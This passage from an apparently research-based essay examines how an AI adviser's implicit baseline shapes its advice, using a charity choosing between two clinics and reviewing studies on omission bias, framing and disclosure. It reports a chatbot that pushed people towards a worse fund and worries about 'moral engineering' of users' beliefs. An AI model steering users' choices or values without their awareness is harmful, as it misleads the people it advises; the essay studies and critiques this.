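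Pilli and Nallur report no effect for their investment question, but they calculated the effect size from the wrong shares. They compared the 74 percent who kept a moderate-risk company they already held with the 78 percent who kept a high-risk one. Those shares will be close whenever people are equally inclined to keep what they have, however strong that inclination is. If the printed counts are right, 78 percent chose the high-risk company when they already held it, compared with 27 percent when they held neither company and 26 percent when they held the moderate-risk one. That would be the largest effect in the experiment.

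In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), the same researchers found that a mentally demanding conversation beforehand strengthened some of these biases. But the chatbot gave no advice in either study. It also changed the facts of the story along with the label, since already holding shares is different from having new money to invest.

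Some evidence suggests that an AI model's wording matters even when the facts stay the same. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. They said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases after reading a summary and 52 percent after reading an original review. But the researchers had picked summaries that changed the tone drastically, for example from negative to positive. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) found such drastic changes in only 1.6 to 4 percent of summaries of Amazon reviews, depending on the model. Milder shifts, such as from positive to neutral, were several times as common.

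### One grant and two truthful replies

Suppose a charity's yearly grant pays for treatment at clinic A, where it saves 10 people. The same sum would save 12 different people at clinic B. The grant ends on 31 December. The trustees have renewed it four times, and renewing it takes one signature. As with the midnight dose, the status quo and the default differ, because clinic A has the money now but will lose it if nobody acts.

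The harm formula of Richens and colleagues can favor different choices depending on the baseline. If the baseline is renewing clinic A's grant, moving the grant to clinic B harms the 10 people at clinic A. Moving it then scores 12 − 10λ, where λ is the degree of harm aversion, and renewing it scores 10, so the formula favors renewal when λ exceeds 0.2. A trustee who counts losses double (λ = 1) would move the grant only if clinic B saved more than 20 people. If the baseline is a lapsed grant, neither choice harms anyone, and the formula favors clinic B by 12 to 10 whatever λ is.

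A trustee who asks an AI adviser what to do could get either of these replies:

- "Ten people a year depend on your grant to clinic A. Moving it to clinic B would save twelve others, but it would take treatment away from those ten. Unless you have a strong reason to change, I would keep supporting A."
- "Your grant ends on 31 December, so you can decide afresh where next year's money goes. It would save ten people at clinic A or twelve at clinic B. Unless you have a strong reason to prefer A, I would fund B."

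Both replies are true, but the first leaves out that the grant is ending, and the second leaves out the four renewals that clinic A may have relied on. That reliance could be a good reason to keep funding the clinic. If it has hired nurses or started long treatments because it expected the money, stopping now could leave people worse off than if the charity had never funded it. The trustee can ask the clinic whether it has done so. Past renewals alone are a much weaker reason to continue.

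### From a baseline to a duty

The first reply can make the trustee feel obliged to stay with clinic A only if four things happen, and the evidence is stronger for some of them than for others.

1. The adviser starts from one baseline. Models often lean towards inaction when a question makes clear which option that is, but nobody has measured which option they treat as "doing nothing" when they advise in their own words. The user's wording may decide it. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), describing the same odds as gains or as losses changed a model's recommendation in 32 percent of 6,644 cases, nearly always between a definite answer and "uncertain".
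2. The adviser describes gains and losses from that baseline. This follows almost automatically, and there is good evidence that people choose differently when a description turns a gain into a loss.
3. The trustee expects the case for change to be stronger than the case for staying. The results on safety budgets and ballot questions support this, and Pilli and Nallur's results suggest that it also happens in a chat.
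4. Staying comes to seem a duty. Here the evidence is weakest. Krügel and colleagues did move people's judgments of what is right, but with advice that openly recommended an answer. The trustee might also think that staying is the better choice without feeling that leaving would be wrong. In the German experiment on organ donation, an opt-out default had only a small effect on what people felt they themselves should do.

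The reply could also skip the third step. A trustee who only wants the decision over with may accept "keep supporting A" without weighing anything, as people seem to have done when Krügel and colleagues removed the reasons from ChatGPT's advice.

### The same adviser for everyone

Human advisers also choose baselines, but they don't all choose the same one. Suppose a thousand charities face the grant decision, and their trustees follow the advice they get. If each charity has its own human adviser, and half the advisers start from each baseline, the grants save 11,000 people. If all the charities consult one AI model, the grants save 10,000 people when it always starts from renewal and 12,000 when it always starts from the lapsed grant. A shared baseline is not worse on average, but the charities would all make the same mistake, with no disagreement between advisers to alert anyone. However,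 a developer can correct one model for every charity at once, which isn't possible with a thousand human advisers.

Asking a second chatbot may not help, since Cheung and colleagues found a lean towards inaction in more than one company's models. If this lean comes from chat training, it could reach millions of people without anyone having decided on it. Lyu and colleagues worry about "moral engineering", in which designers shape users' moral beliefs without the users noticing. An AI adviser's choice of baseline could have the same effect even if no designer intended it.

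An AI model trained on human judgments can also amplify a bias in them and then strengthen that bias in the people it advises. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) describes a study in which people judged faces that were an even mix of happy and sad, and called them sad 53 percent of the time. An AI model trained on their answers labelled the faces sad 65 percent of the time. People who then took the model's advice called them sad 61 percent of the time, an increase that did not occur when they took advice from other people. The effect might be weaker for moral advice, since people often start with firmer views.

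A hospital or a court might want to set an AI adviser's baseline itself by giving it instructions. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, tested whether older GPT models would follow such instructions. They gave the models 41 dilemmas and told them to follow moral rules, seek the best overall result or balance the two. GPT-4 essentially ignored the instruction to follow rules. GPT-o3-mini followed it but did not balance rules against results when told to. Without instructions, the models chose the best overall result more often than people did, which suggests that not every model leans towards inaction in every dilemma.

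### What an adviser could do differently

An adviser could state both baselines. For the trustee, it might write: "If you see the money as clinic A's, moving it takes treatment from ten people. If you see next year's money as unassigned, clinic B saves two more. Which view fits depends partly on what you led clinic A to expect." The trustee could then judge an assumption that would otherwise stay hidden. Doing this in every conversation would be tedious, so the adviser could compare the options from each plausible baseline and mention both only when the recommendation changes. If clinic B saved 50 people, it would be the better choice on the renewal baseline at any λ below 4, and most trustees could ignore the choice of baseline.

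There is little direct evidence that having an AI adviser state two baselines would work. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff gave people advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When the two disagreed, people relied on the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed, and it mattered little which adviser had given it. This is encouraging because it suggests that people do compare conflicting recommendations. The method might still make the model's own answers more biased, since imagining the reversed default made omission bias worse in tests by Lee and colleagues. However, an adviser that states two baselines would also compare the two answers, which their prompt did not ask for.

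Restating the question in a standard form reduces some framing effects. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, putting the odds into one format cut the rate of changed recommendations from 34 to 7 percent. But the gains and losses in that study described the same odds, while the grant's end date and its four renewals are different facts, and a standard format can't determine which to start from. General instructions to avoid bias are not reliable either. The UC San Diego researchers tried 18 ways of reducing distortions in AI output, and none worked for every model and situation.

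Another remedy is active choice, in which the adviser gives neither option the advantage of inaction and asks, "Next year's money can go to clinic A or clinic B. Which do you choose?" But the trustee came for advice, and this question offers none. It also omits the grant's end date and clinic A's reliance on the grant, and that reliance may be morally important. The grant still ends if the trustee puts off answering until January.

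An AI adviser that recommends nothing can still influence people's priorities. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), researchers instructed ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to help people think through dilemmas without recommending an action or promoting any value. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards more personal concerns.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to add, but its effect depends heavily on what the adviser discloses. In experiments by Krügel and colleagues, telling people that advice came from ChatGPT hardly weakened its influence. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut the share of people who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points, and the effect was just as large when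 people knew that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the sale. These results agree with the earlier finding that warnings about a default seldom remove its effect.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found that people agreed less with moral judgments they believed an AI had written, whoever had actually written them. The participants were guessing the source, so some may have attributed a judgment to an AI because they already disliked it. The finding therefore may not mean that labelling AI advice would make users more careful.

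An AI adviser could state its baseline, for example by writing "I have treated renewing the grant as the starting point, although it ends on 31 December." The trustee would then know which assumption to question and could ask for the same advice from the other starting point. Users can't work out what to correct if they know only that the adviser is an AI or that a bank owns it. Nobody has yet tested this kind of baseline disclosure.
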